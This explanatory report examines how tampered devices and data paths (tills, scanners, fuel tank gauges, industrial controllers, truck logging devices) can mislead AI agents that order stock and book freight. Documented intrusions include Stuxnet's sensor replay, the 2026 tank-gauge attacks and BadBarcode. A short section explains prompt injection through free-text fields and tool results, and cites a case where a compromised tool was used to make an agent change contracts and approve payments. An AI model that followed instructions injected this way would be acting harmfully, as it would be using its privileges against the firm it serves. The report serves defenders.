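# Compromised devices and AI agent decisions: false operational data, device trust and compliance checks

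## How does a device reading become an AI agent's decision?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to read data, decide and act through other systems. Companies now use agents for operational work such as ordering stock, booking lorries and planning repairs. The agent works from records, most of which begin at an endpoint. An endpoint is a device at the edge of a network that produces or receives data, such as a till, a handheld scanner, a vehicle tracker, a robot or a temperature sensor. Anyone who controls the endpoint, or a system between it and the agent, can change what the agent does without breaking into the agent. A false reading is a value or record that reaches the agent and does not match the world because someone has interfered with it.

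Some endpoints belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts industrial control, building automation and transport systems as OT. In a shop, the controller on the cold store is OT, while the till is ordinary IT. OT equipment is often less secure than IT. Older OT hardware has limited authentication and no encryption because its designers expected it to sit on an isolated network, as Krans and Idzikowski (2026), engineers at ACS, which builds industrial control systems, point out in *Agentic AI in OT*.

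### From the till to the order

Suppose a small supermarket sells 20 cartons of milk a day, and an agent places a milk order every evening. The order should bring stock up to three days of sales plus a reserve of 15 cartons, so the target is 3 × 20 + 15 = 75. Tonight 30 cartons remain and no delivery is on its way, so the agent should order 45.

Both inputs, the 20 and the 30, depend on the tills, because every sale adds to the sales history and reduces the recorded stock. The record of each sale passes through several systems before it reaches the agent, and different people can alter it in each one.

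| Step | What happens to the sale | Who can change it there |
|---|---|---|
| Till | The cashier scans a barcode, and the till writes a record with product, quantity, time and till number | The cashier, the till's administrator, the firm that maintains its software, an intruder on the till |
| Gateway | A computer in the shop collects the records of all tills, converts them to one format and sends them on | Its administrator or an intruder; anyone on the shop's network, if the records travel without protection |
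| Message broker | A server receives messages sorted by topic and passes a copy to every program that subscribes | The broker's administrator; any account with permission to publish sales messages |
| Database | A program adds the sale to the history and subtracts it from recorded stock | Database administrators, other programs with write access, staff who correct counts |
| Tool call | The agent requests milk sales and stock from a small program (a tool), which queries the database and returns text | Whoever writes, hosts or updates the tool |
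| Prompt | Software places the tool's answer in the model's input, next to the agent's instructions and stored notes | Whoever edits the instructions or notes; whoever writes any other text that enters the input |
| Decision | The model settles on a quantity | The model's supplier; the staff who configure the agent |
| Action | The agent submits the order to the supplier's system | Anyone with access to the ordering account; a manager, where large orders need approval |

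Now suppose someone who controls one till adds 30 cartons of sales that never took place. The day's recorded sales rise to 50 and recorded stock drops to zero. If the forecast gives the latest day a weight of one fifth, expected daily sales rise to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26, and the target rises to 3 × 26 + 15 = 93. The agent orders 93 cartons instead of 45, although 30 are still in the fridge. The false sales increase the order in two ways, by raising the forecast and by lowering the recorded stock. False data can just as easily reduce the order. If a tampered scanner sends a count of 75, the agent orders nothing, and the milk runs out midway through the second day.

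In both cases the fault is in the data, and the model makes no mistake. Two terms help describe the fault. Data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorization since it was created. Provenance is a record of which device produced a piece of data, when, and what has handled it since. Stock databases often lose provenance early because they keep a running total and not the scans behind it. When the tool returns "milk: 0", the answer doesn't show which till the data came from.

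Many people can also legitimately affect the inventory total. Walmart's *Introducing Scintilla In-Store* (2026) describes software that field representatives, who visit shops on behalf of third parties, use to help keep the inventory record correct when goods move on the shelf. This usually makes the record more accurate, but it also gives defenders more accounts to consider.

The later steps deserve as much attention as the till but get less. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An intruder compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent did everything under its own identity.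 The milk order would also look normal in the logs, with a valid account, an approved supplier and a plausible quantity.

A device reading can pass through more than one agent before it affects a decision. S&P Global (2025) reports on a chain at the US freight broker C.H. Robinson, in which data from one agent flow to another that updates the company's platform and feeds its predicted arrival times. A false value at the start of such a chain reaches the next agent as another agent's output, so it looks better sourced than it is.

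### Three sources of falsehood

A compromised device creates the false data itself. The till in the example records 30 sales that never happened, and a digital signature on its records would not help, because the till would sign the false sales along with the real ones. A defender needs evidence about the software on the till, which attestation (signed evidence from a device about what it runs) is meant to provide. The same applies to a fuel-tank gauge that an intruder controls.

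When the path is compromised, the till correctly records 20 cartons, but something downstream changes the number to 50. An intruder on the gateway can rewrite the record. An intruder with a publishing account on the broker can leave the real message alone and add a fake one that looks like it. Here a signature from the till helps if it remains valid after the gateway changes the format and a program further along checks it, but neither is guaranteed. Krans and Idzikowski advise plant owners to route old devices through hardened gateways, which is sensible, but other systems must then rely on the gateway to confirm that data from every device behind it is genuine.

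The last possibility is that a working device is shown a false scene. A customer sticks the barcode of one product on another. Someone stacks empty cartons in front of a shelf camera, or rests an ice pack against the thermometer in the cold store. The device works as its maker intended and data integrity holds from end to end, but the reading is false. Cryptography cannot detect this, and only a comparison with some other observation can expose it.

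These attacks differ in reach as well as in remedy. Staging a false scene usually requires someone to be at the shelf, and it affects only that shelf. Controlling a gateway affects a whole shop, and controlling a shared broker or the tills' software updates could affect every branch at once.

Shops also have many wrong records that nobody falsified, caused by miscounts, breakage and theft. These are not false readings in the sense used here, but they cause the same errors in the agent's orders. They also make deliberate falsification harder to notice, because staff who correct the milk count every week will not suspect an attack when one happens.

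### False values and hidden instructions

The false data described so far consisted of numbers, or of objects that were turned into numbers, but the same path also carries text, such as product names, supplier remarks, a driver's note or an error message from a label printer. A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream, so it can follow an instruction hidden in the data, such as a sentence in a remarks field. This is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the model, and mentions web search as one route for such text into the prompt. An endpoint with a free-text field would be another route.

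Defenders should distinguish false values from injected instructions because the damage they can cause has different limits. A false value leaves the agent's task unchanged but corrupts a premise. At worst, it leads to an action that the agent would properly take in some possible state of the shop, leaving the shop with too much milk or none. An injected instruction can replace the task, so the agent could do anything it has permission to do, including actions unrelated to milk.

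False readings and hidden instructions also need mostly different defenses. A field that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 500 cannot contain a sentence, so strict formats make it much harder to send hidden instructions. But the field will still accept a false reading of 50, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions won't catch it because the number contains none.

People can also steer an agent by talking to it. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where an agent ordered the stock and set the prices. People soon manipulated the agent. This is evidence about persuasion, not about whether an agent notices a false stock count, which researchers have begun to test.

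### What changes when an agent replaces the dashboard

Before the agent, an employee might have looked at a dashboard and typed in the order. That employee might not have caught the error, because the dashboard would have shown the same false zero. Krans and Idzikowski also argue that dashboards rarely lead to effective action, because people are poor at connecting data from different parts of a plant. In their example, a change of welder on a production line introduces electrical noise that makes a separate machine fault now and then. The cause is in the data from the start, but an operator may take a long time to find it, and an agent that reads both data streams might find it sooner.

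What the employee did have was a second source. She could walk over to the fridge.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, put an AI agent named Mona in charge of an experimental café in Stockholm. In its first week of ordering, the agent bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. No one had falsified any data. The baristas caught the mistakes because they were in the kitchen, but only after the orders had gone out.

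*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries, recommends keeping this second source available. It suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, including human senses. It urges caution with systems that control equipment directly, since "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

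Speed leaves less time for such a check. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that its agents take 32 seconds to quote a price and 90 seconds to process an order. At that pace, a false figure can become a commitment in about two minutes. I think scale matters more, though I have no figure to support that. To corrupt most of the decisions made by a thousand shop managers, someone would have to deceive most of the managers, whereas a single agent making those decisions from one data feed would need to be deceived only once. C.H. Robinson's agents handle appointments across 42,000 locations.

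Older automation also acted on false data. The milk calculation above needs no AI, and a decades-old reorder rule would have bought the same 93 cartons. The head of Shelf Engine, a forecasting company, said its software "focuses purely on forecasting and submitting the order" (FoodNavigator-USA, *Dollar General turns to AI-based Shelf Engine to sustainably grow produce business*, January 2024). Its client Dollar General, a US discount chain, had 18,000 stores at the time. Industrial controllers have followed fixed rules on sensor input for far longer.

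False readings can also mislead a simple reorder rule, but an agent can do more in response to one, such as emailing the supplier, changing the price and rescheduling a delivery. An agent also opens a route for hidden instructions, which a reorder rule does not have. Errors are harder to investigate afterward too, because engineers usually build some randomness into language models, according to CISA's guidance, and the same false input may not produce the same order twice.

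### Which decisions agents make in 2026

Freight is furthest along in using AI agents. C.H. Robinson announced in March 2026 that hundreds of connected agents work in its operations, on tasks including pricing, orders, appointments, freight tracking and arrival times. In July its chief executive told Brady (2026), in *C.H. Robinson's CEO is running his AI transformation on Lean principles*, that agents now track loads, schedule appointments and answer requests for quotes, work that hundreds of people used to do. The company is describing its own product, but it says these agents are already in use.

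According to DHL (2025), AI agents in its contract logistics division were already booking appointments, phoning for transport status and coordinating urgent warehouse work by November 2025. When an agent phones for transport status, the reading can be a driver's spoken answer. DHL's *Unlocking the Power of AI in Supply Chain* (2026), a slide deck from April, places fully autonomous planning and execution in a later wave than today's AI assistants.

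In retail, it is harder to tell whether software or staff make the decisions, and Walmart is the best example. In July 2025, Walmart (2025) described "self-healing inventory" that detects imbalances in stock and automatically redirects products. In an undated statement, Walmart says agents do work ranging from deciding where inventory sits to coordinating delivery. Indira Uppuluri, who runs its supply chain technology, told Supply Chain Dive that its systems can correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention". But in the response to a sudden fire that she described to CIO Dive (2026), the systems proposed actions and employees carried them out. Both accounts are probably true, with software handling routine stock movements and staff handling disruptions.

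Elsewhere in retail, much of the news concerns rollouts and intentions:

- Dollar General is putting in AI forecasting and replenishment across its North American operations, as Stroh (2026), in *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*, reported in September. The supplier, RELEX Solutions (2026), gives the size of the job as more than 21,000 stores and about 18,000 products. Neither calls the system an agent.
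- Gap, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's joined Dollar General in describing AI work, agentic systems included, on their recent earnings calls, according to Gross (2026), in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, 'smart' shopping*.
- Experts who spoke to Wells (2026), in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*, advised grocers in July to start "laying the rails for agentic operations", which suggests that many had not.
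- Zebra Technologies, which sells scanners and handheld computers to shops, has an interest in the claim by its security architect Shankavaram, in *Securing agentic AI in retail*, that agents can place supplier orders autonomously. He names no shop where they do.

In September, Geller (2026) reported in *Retailers tamp down shadow AI but struggle to oversee agentic sprawl* that the security firm Netskope sees retailers moving quickly from experiments to widespread use of AI, with poor visibility of what their agents do. That finding covers AI use in general, so it gives little indication of how many agents order stock.

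The closest real counterparts to the milk agent are Andon Labs' experiments. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that an agent chooses the products and sets the prices in the company's San Francisco shop. The agent at its Stockholm café manages inventory and hiring, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent in each business directs other agents that handle procurement and logistics. Andon Labs' staff still approve the San Francisco agent's significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

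Factories and plants have gone the least far in letting agents act on their own. Krans and Idzikowski wrote in July 2026 that most industrial agents monitor equipment and notify people, and that control without human intervention remains a long-term aim. In their typical case, an agent notices that failures track the number of operating cycles rather than calendar time, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. An operator reviews the evidence and decides. But the agent selected that evidence from the machine's own data, so an operator who doesn't inspect the machine is checking a possibly false reading against data from the same source.

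## Have industrial sensors been made to report false readings?

Yes, and the best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that replayed recorded sensor values while it attacked an Iranian uranium plant. In 2026 intruders broke into fuel tank gauges across the United States and, according to press reports, changed the levels shown on some of them. Hackers whom US agencies link to Iran also altered data on operators' screens at US utilities and other sites.

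News reports often group these cases with attacks that only stopped equipment, but the difference matters for an AI agent. If an intruder switches off a pump, the agent can respond because the pressure sensors still show the pressure falling. It has no reason to respond if the intruder changes the pressure reading instead.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The Stuxnet malware attacked programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that read sensors and operate valves, motors and other equipment. At Iran's Natanz plant, Siemens controllers ran and protected centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer, explained one version of the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal values from the sensors of the centrifuges' protection system. It then interfered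 with valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying the recording in a loop, so operators saw a plant running normally.

The controller's own protection program kept running during the attack, but it also received the recorded values, which never met its conditions for a shutdown. It was the closest thing at Natanz to an AI agent, because it applied its rules correctly to false data and took no action. The sensors worked throughout, but Stuxnet falsified their readings inside the controller before any person or program used them.

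Replayed values are hard to recognize because they are real measurements taken earlier. But an attacker needs to know a plant very well to choose what to record and when to replay it. Journalists and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The people who broke into American fuel gauges in 2026 needed far less skill than Stuxnet's creators.

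### What a tank gauge measures, and who could reach it

An automatic tank gauge is a small computer that monitors a fuel tank. It tracks the fuel level, temperature and moisture, records deliveries, tests for leaks and raises alarms. Nearly every fueling station in the United States uses one, according to the security firm Rapid7 (2015). Airports, hospitals, military bases, data centers and other sites that store large volumes of fuel also have them, according to *Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet* (Umbelino, 2026), written for the security firm Bitsight.

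Station staff rely on the gauge to warn them of a leak. Fuel companies also read many gauges remotely to schedule deliveries and keep the records that environmental inspectors ask for, according to the *Urgent Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) from Energy Marketers of America, a trade association.

Most gauges still use a command language that dates from consoles built decades ago for a serial cable. Owners who wanted to read their tanks remotely later connected that cable to the internet. The language has no login, according to *Iran-linked Operators Suspected in ATG Breaches* (2026), a study by the internet-scanning company Censys. Some consoles let the owner protect the connection with a password, but in 2015 Rapid7 noted that few owners did so and counted about 5,800 exposed gauges. Little had improved a decade later, when Umbelino's scans found an average of 4,815 exposed addresses a month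 in the United States during 2025.

Anyone could read these gauges as well as change them. In May 2026 about 60% of the exposed gauge services that Censys found worldwide returned the station's name and address along with live fuel volumes. An intruder could therefore learn a station's normal readings before replacing them.

Exposure fell quickly after warnings went out. Umbelino counted 3,850 exposed US addresses in April 2026 and 2,354 in June, 56% below the March peak. Internet providers often give devices new addresses, which can make a gauge seem to vanish, so he compared gauges on the most common type of connection with those on a rarer one. Between January and June, the number of exposed addresses fell by 65% on the common type and 4% on the rarer one. He estimates that about three quarters of the addresses that disappeared from the common type were real removals rather than address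 changes. The rarer type still had more than 800 exposed addresses in June, and the owners of those gauges may think they are safe. A gauge behind a firewall keeps its old flaws, which an intruder already inside the company's network can use.

### What the intruders changed

The earliest intrusion with a known date was on or around 8 March. Someone accessed gauges that apparently had no password or security code and changed their alarm levels, according to *Automatic Tank Gauge Manipulation by Malicious Cyber Threat Actors* (2026), a memo from the US Energy Department's Energy Threat Analysis Center. By 14 April the Energy Marketers of America knew of attacks in Tennessee and elsewhere. One convenience store chain had at least 15 affected tanks, and at some stations the intruders had deleted tank and sensor information.

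The most detailed account from the field is *Lessons from the Summer’s ATG Attacks*, by PDS Solutions, a company that monitors tank gauges for fuel sellers. Some Franklin consoles lost all their programming, and a technician had to visit to re-enter the tank measurements, alarm thresholds, products and sensor settings. On Veeder-Root consoles, intruders mostly changed the tank names and left the rest alone. The company saw incidents on both US coasts and in Canada, all at sites reachable from the public internet.

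None of these accounts describes a false fuel level. That claim comes from a CNN report in May, Lyngaas's *Hackers have breached tank readers at US gas stations*, which cites unnamed sources briefed on the activity. They said the hackers had in some cases changed the displayed readings but not the fuel in the tanks. The sources knew of no physical damage or harm. Censys repeats the claim but credits CNN. ThreatHunter.ai's *What We Actually Know About Iranian Cyber Activity Against U.S. Targets* (2026), a security firm's review of the year's claims, found no official disclosure behind a similar entry in a think tank's list of incidents.

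CNN's sources were probably right that intruders changed readings, since the sources had been briefed and the intruders' access would have allowed it. But "display readings" could include a tank's name, and Lyngaas does not report how large the changes were, how long they lasted or whether the false levels were too high or too low. The evidence for changed names, changed alarm levels and deleted data is stronger. A wrong tank name can also make a reading false, because it attaches a correct volume to the wrong fuel.

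On 2 June CISA and seven other US agencies published a fact sheet on the intrusions. They confirmed that intruders had compromised gauges and modified them by sending commands. They also listed what someone with this access could do:

- change product identifiers, tank volumes, pump controls and network settings
- leave operators unable to see how full a tank is
- switch off alerts, so that a leak could continue unnoticed

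The agencies listed what "could" happen and did not say that the intruders had changed any tank volumes. Bitsight has shown in its laboratory that a compromised gauge can also do physical damage. Its researchers switched a connected relay on and off until it burned out.

### Who did it

The agencies wrote in the fact sheet that the US government had not yet attributed the activity to any state or group. The next day, NSA (2026) called the intruders "unattributed". No US agency appears to have publicly named a culprit since.

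CNN's sources and the fuel industry suspected Iran. According to Lyngaas, officials did so partly because Iran has a history of targeting tank gauges. When the security firm Trend Micro put decoy gauges online in 2015, a pro-Iran group soon attacked them. In 2021 Sky News cited internal documents from Iran's Revolutionary Guard that named tank gauges as a possible target. But CNN's sources cautioned that investigators might never establish whether Iran was responsible, because the hackers left little forensic evidence.

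Iran's past interest in gauges is weak evidence that it was behind these intrusions. The Energy Threat Analysis Center warned that public tools and articles made the intrusions "trivial", so many people could have carried them out.

### Attacks on controllers and water systems

US agencies did link Iran to a separate series of attacks on PLCs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 7 April and updated on 22 July, describes intrusions in water, energy and local government since at least March. The intruders changed controller programs and manipulated data on operators' displays. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

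The intruders in the 2026 attacks altered displays, but the agencies' account of the impact does not describe what operators saw. The screens may have shown believable false values or obvious nonsense. In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices, equipment at US water utilities displayed an anti-Israel message, which was plainly not a sensor reading. The agencies classed the 2026 display changes as data manipulation, using a standard catalogue of attack techniques that lists defacement separately. This suggests that the screens showed false values, though the values may not have been convincing.

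The clearest deception in the advisory involves alarms. At one site, the intruders kept the controller's working program and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled critical alarms and shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning the operators. If an AI agent treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that equipment is safe, a missing alarm can mislead it as much as a false reading.

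The attacks on water systems in the summer of 2026 were mainly disruptive. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gives the widest count of affected states, based on unnamed sources. According to ThreatHunter.ai, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned on 30 July of intrusions in at least seven states that had caused flooding and loss of pressure. In Georgia, hackers shut down a pump station, and the utility's customers had to boil their water. These accounts include no reports of falsified readings. Pressure did fall, so a working sensor would have shown the drop.

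Officials were less consistent about who attacked the water systems. *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government blamed Iran, but the 30 July warning named no country. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the water industry, obtained by DiMolfetta, that mentioned Iran without presenting direct evidence that the country was behind the latest incident in Minnesota.

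On 19 August five US agencies published the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which describes preparation for an attack. Unnamed hackers were probing Siemens controllers with AI-written scripts that were disguised as monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies reported no altered displays, and Siemens told Starks that it had not seen an increase in attacks.

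The targets include the S7-300 and S7-400 series, the controller families that Stuxnet attacked. Brian Proctor, who runs the security-testing company Frenos, told Starks that attackers who have mapped a controller's data know what normal data looks like, and therefore what an operator would miss. Attackers need the same knowledge to make a replay convincing.

The newest campaign affects Britain as well as the United States. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, reports that Palo Alto Networks attributes it to CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group behind the 2023 attacks. The group has moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. Sabotage could mean stopping a safety computer or corrupting the values it uses, and an agent would be much more likely to notice a stopped computer than corrupted values.

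### What a false tank level would do to a fuel order

No public account of the gauge intrusions includes an automatic order based on a changed reading. The effects below are inferences, and the figures are invented.

Suppose a gasoline tank can safely hold 9,000 gallons and the station sells 2,000 a day. An agent reads the gauge every evening. If the level is below 5,000 gallons, it orders enough to fill the tank, for delivery the following evening. Tonight the tank holds 4,000, and 2,000 should remain when the truck arrives, so the agent should order 7,000.

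Now suppose an intruder makes the gauge show 4,000 gallons too many. Tonight's reading is 8,000, so the agent orders nothing. Tomorrow evening the reading is 6,000 and the agent again orders nothing, although only 2,000 gallons remain. On the third evening the gauge shows 4,000 and the agent places an order, but the tank is already empty and the station has no gasoline to sell for a full day.

After the first jump, this false level falls by 2,000 gallons a day, matching the sales figures. If the intruder had frozen the gauge at 8,000 gallons, the agent would never have ordered fuel, but a level that stays the same while the station is selling fuel is easier to catch.

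A gauge that reads too low is less likely to stop sales than one that reads too high. If the tank holds 7,000 gallons and the gauge shows 3,000, the agent orders 8,000. When the truck arrives, the tank holds 5,000 and has room for only 4,000. A driver who measures the tank with a dipstick will find the error and take half the load away, but one who checks the space on the gauge is relying on the same compromised device. Overfill valves make a spill less likely, so the usual result would be a wasted trip and perhaps a late delivery to another station.

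Other changes would affect the order in different ways:

| Change to the gauge | Evidence from 2026 | Likely effect on an automatic order |
|---|---|---|
| Level too high or too low | Lyngaas' unnamed sources report changed readings, without saying in which direction | A late or missing order, or a delivery that does not fit |
| Names of two tanks swapped | PDS Solutions saw changed names but does not report a swap | The agent orders the wrong fuel |
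| Alarm level changed | The Energy Threat Analysis Center reports it | No effect if the agent reads the level itself; a late or early order if it waits for a low-fuel alarm |
| Data deleted | The Energy Marketers of America report it | No order if the agent stops; an oversized order if its software treats a missing value as zero |

The changes with the best evidence would therefore do less harm to an agent that reads fuel levels directly than the changes reported by unnamed sources. The exception is missing data, because its effect depends on how the software's developers chose to handle it, and they may not have considered intruders.

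### Has a false reading deceived an AI agent?

No public incident appears to show an AI agent acting on a false reading. The advisories and press reports on the 2026 intrusions do not mention such a case, and Stuxnet predates these agents. Of these sources, only the August advisory mentions AI, which the attackers used to write their scripts.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A technician can see that a console has lost its programming, and an employee may notice a strange tank name. But an order based on a plausible false level would look as normal in the logs as the false milk order. If the station then runs dry, its managers may well blame the forecast or a faulty probe, and they have little reason to publish what went wrong.

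## What can a compromised till, scanner or vehicle tracker falsify?

A compromised till can falsify records of sales, prices, refunds and the resulting stock deductions. A scanner can falsify records of what a warehouse has received and shipped, and where it keeps its stock. A vehicle tracker can misreport a truck's position, its driver's hours and the state of its engine or load. Agents that order goods and book freight depend on these devices far more than on industrial controllers.

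The evidence of falsified data is stronger for trackers and tills than for scanners. Thieves used false tracking coordinates in at least one large cargo theft in 2026, and dishonest business owners have long deleted sales from their own tills. Researchers have shown that attackers can use scanners to get into a company's computers, but in the best-known scanner case the intruders copied data without changing it.

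### Tills

A till records sales, prices, refunds, discounts and cancelled sales, and the retailer's systems adjust the recorded stock to match. Ordering agents use these records. A pricing agent may also use the sales to judge whether a discount worked, and a fraud-detection agent may search the refunds for cashiers who issue too many.

The most famous attacks on tills stole card data and left sales records unchanged. In 2013, criminals put malware on the tills of the US retailer Target and copied about 40 million payment card numbers. Card thieves want a till to work normally, since each new customer brings another card. The sales records stay correct, so an ordering agent would still buy the right amount. Reports of hacked tills are therefore poor evidence that anyone has falsified sales.

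In 2017, ERPScan, a security company that specialized in SAP's business software, examined SAP POS, a system that connects a shop's tills to a central server. It found that the server carried out important commands without checking whether the sender had permission. An intruder could use every legitimate function of the system, including changing prices and remotely starting or stopping tills, according to ERPScan's *Critical Vulnerabilities in SAP POS Allowing Hackers to Buy Everything*. The company filmed a demonstration of the attack.

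The attacker first had to get into the retailer's network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SAP POS Flaw Allows Hackers to Change Pricing*. SecurityWeek's *PoS Flaws Allow Hackers to Steal Card Data, Change Prices* reports that the attacker could then steal card data and lower the price of chosen items. NVD's *CVE-2017-15293 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that the server let people read and erase files, or shut down its software, without logging in. The entry does not mention price changes, and the evidence for those is ERPScan's own demonstration.

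It is also hard to tell how many shops were at risk. ERPScan pointed out that 80% of the retailers in Forbes's list of the 2,000 largest companies use SAP's retail software, but that figure covers all of SAP's products for retailers, not just the till system.

A changed price affects an agent less directly than an invented sale does. Suppose an intruder cuts the price of a laptop to one dollar and buys it. The till correctly records that one laptop left the shop, so the agent orders one replacement. The recorded price is also what the customer paid, and only the assumption that the retailer chose it is false. One odd sale will hardly change a forecast.

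A smaller discount on a popular product could distort the agent's decisions more. If an intruder takes 20% off coffee for a week, customers buy more of it, and an agent with no record of the discount will forecast that the higher sales will continue. It then orders too much coffee for the following week, when the price is back to normal. Stopping the tills has the opposite effect, because the shop sells nothing and software that cannot distinguish a stopped till from a quiet day will lower its forecast.

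A cashier can falsify a refund without any intruder's help by refunding an item that nobody brought back and keeping the money. The system then adds the item to recorded stock, so the agent counts on stock that isn't there. Each false refund is small, but repeated ones for the same expensive product can make the agent order it too late.

Owners also falsify till records. Tax authorities in several countries have prosecuted restaurants and shops for using "zappers", programs that delete sales from a till to hide income. The owner knows the sales history is wrong, but in a franchise the head office may run the ordering agent without knowing this. If the deleted sales also disappear from the stock calculation, the agent's data will show low demand and full shelves, and the agent will send too little stock.

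Of these cases, the zapper comes closest to producing the false readings that would mislead an ordering agent, because it changes the number of recorded sales. ERPScan demonstrated control over prices instead. An intruder inventing sales would also have to account for the missing money, since a false cash sale leaves the drawer short and a false card sale has no matching bank payment.

### Scanners

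A handheld scanner updates a company's records of where its stock is. A worker scans a pallet when it arrives (a receipt), the shelf where she puts it, and each item she takes for an order (a pick). An ordering agent uses receipts to work out which deliveries are still due. A warehouse agent uses the recorded locations to send people or robots to the right shelf, and a freight agent may treat the last scan at the loading dock as a sign that the truck can leave.

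A thief could use a compromised scanner to overstate a delivery. If 30 cases arrive and the scanner reports 40, the company pays for ten cases it never received, and the agent delays the next order because the stock count is too high. If the recorded location is false, the total is still right, but nobody can find the goods, so the agent promises customers stock that the warehouse can't deliver.

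In 2014 the security firm TrapX reported that a Chinese manufacturer had sold scanners with malware already on them, in an operation TrapX named Zombie Zero. The firm found the malware while testing security at a shipping company, where 16 of the 48 scanners carried it, according to Nextgov's *Hackers track where shipments go with tainted inventory scanners* (2014). Computerworld reported that software available for download on the manufacturer's website contained the same malware. A customer who wiped a scanner and reinstalled the official software could therefore have reinfected it.

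Once an infected scanner joined a company's wireless network, the malware searched for servers with "finance" in their names and broke into them. These servers ran enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to manage their accounts, orders and stock. The intruders copied financial, customer and shipping data. Nextgov counted seven affected shipping and logistics companies. Later in July, Lemos (2014), in *'Zombie Zero' Cyber-Attacks Hit Logistics, Robotic Firms for Months*, put the number at eight or more and dated the earliest break-ins to May 2013.

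All these reports rely on TrapX, which sold security products and did not name the manufacturer. Fudzilla reported that the manufacturer denied knowing of any infection. TrapX suspected the Chinese government, partly because it traced the network of infected machines to a vocational school near the manufacturer. TrapX's claim that the scanners contained malware is more credible than its theory about who put it there, because TrapX could examine the scanners.

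Zombie Zero is evidence that a device can arrive already compromised, but the reports describe theft of data and give no evidence that anyone falsified a stock record. Spies have a reason to leave records correct, since false ones would be less useful to them and might attract attention. An agent working from the affected companies' records would probably have made the same decisions as before. But the intruders had reached the servers where a company keeps its stock records. Someone who could also write to such a server could change the count for every warehouse at once and would no longer need the scanners.

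Even a scanner that is free of malware can pass on a harmful code. In 2015 Yang Yu and Hyperchem Ma of Xuanwu Lab, a security research group at the Chinese company Tencent, demonstrated an attack called BadBarcode. Help Net Security's *BadBarcode* (2015) explains that many scanners work as keyboards, so the computer treats a scanned code as typing. Yu and Ma made codes that contained more than a product number. In one demonstration, scanning a single boarding pass opened a window on the computer where an attacker could run commands.

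Tencent's Xuanwu Lab confirmed the weakness in 16 scanner models, each from a different maker, including Honeywell, Datalogic and Denso. The lab's *BadBarcode Vulnerability* concludes that the vast majority of the world's scanners are vulnerable. Testing 16 models can't establish that, but the range of makers suggests that the cause is the keyboard design rather than one company's mistake.

One defense is for the stock program to accept only digits. Sophos' *Forget badBIOS, here comes badBarcode* (2015) recommends a check of this kind but warns that it may not be enough, because the operating system can act on special keys before the stock program receives them. If the scanner allows it, a company can avoid this problem by having codes sent directly to the stock program instead of as keyboard input.

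BadBarcode resembles prompt injection, but its instructions go to the computer attached to the scanner and never reach the language model, so a filter on the agent's input would not stop them. Attackers who control that computer could then send the agent ordinary-looking receipts and counts. Yu and Ma took control of the computer but did not falsify stock records.

### Vehicle trackers

A truck can carry several devices that fleet managers loosely call trackers. One may report the truck's position, another the trailer's temperature, and a third the driver's hours. Freight agents use these data to predict arrival times, book unloading slots and choose a driver for the next load. Maintenance agents use engine data to decide when a truck needs a repair.

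Since December 2017, US rules have required many heavy vehicles to carry an electronic logging device, which records driving hours so that inspectors can check whether drivers rest enough. It plugs into the truck's diagnostic port, reads data such as engine hours and distance from the truck's internal network, and adds a satellite position. Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024), in *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*, reverse-engineered the software of a common model. They found that someone within wireless range could replace that software, because the device checked new software for damage but not for a signature showing who had made it.

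The researchers tested this on an empty airfield with a 2014 Kenworth truck moving at about 20 miles per hour. A passenger in a car alongside installed their modified software on the logging device in about 14 seconds. Roughly 20 seconds later, the device began sending commands to the engine and the truck slowed down. The researchers had chosen to slow the truck rather than speed it up for safety reasons.

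Jepson and colleagues also designed a program that could spread from truck to truck. They showed it spreading between two development boards with the same type of chip as the logging devices, but did not build a version for the devices themselves. The spread took less than 30 seconds in good conditions. In a full truck park, the boards could connect at up to about 120 feet.

The study is strong evidence that an attacker can take over a logging device and weaker evidence that the attacker can falsify its records. The researchers say modified software could manipulate data at will, which is very plausible because the same software writes the log. But in their experiment they changed the truck's speed, and did not send a fleet manager false hours or engine data.

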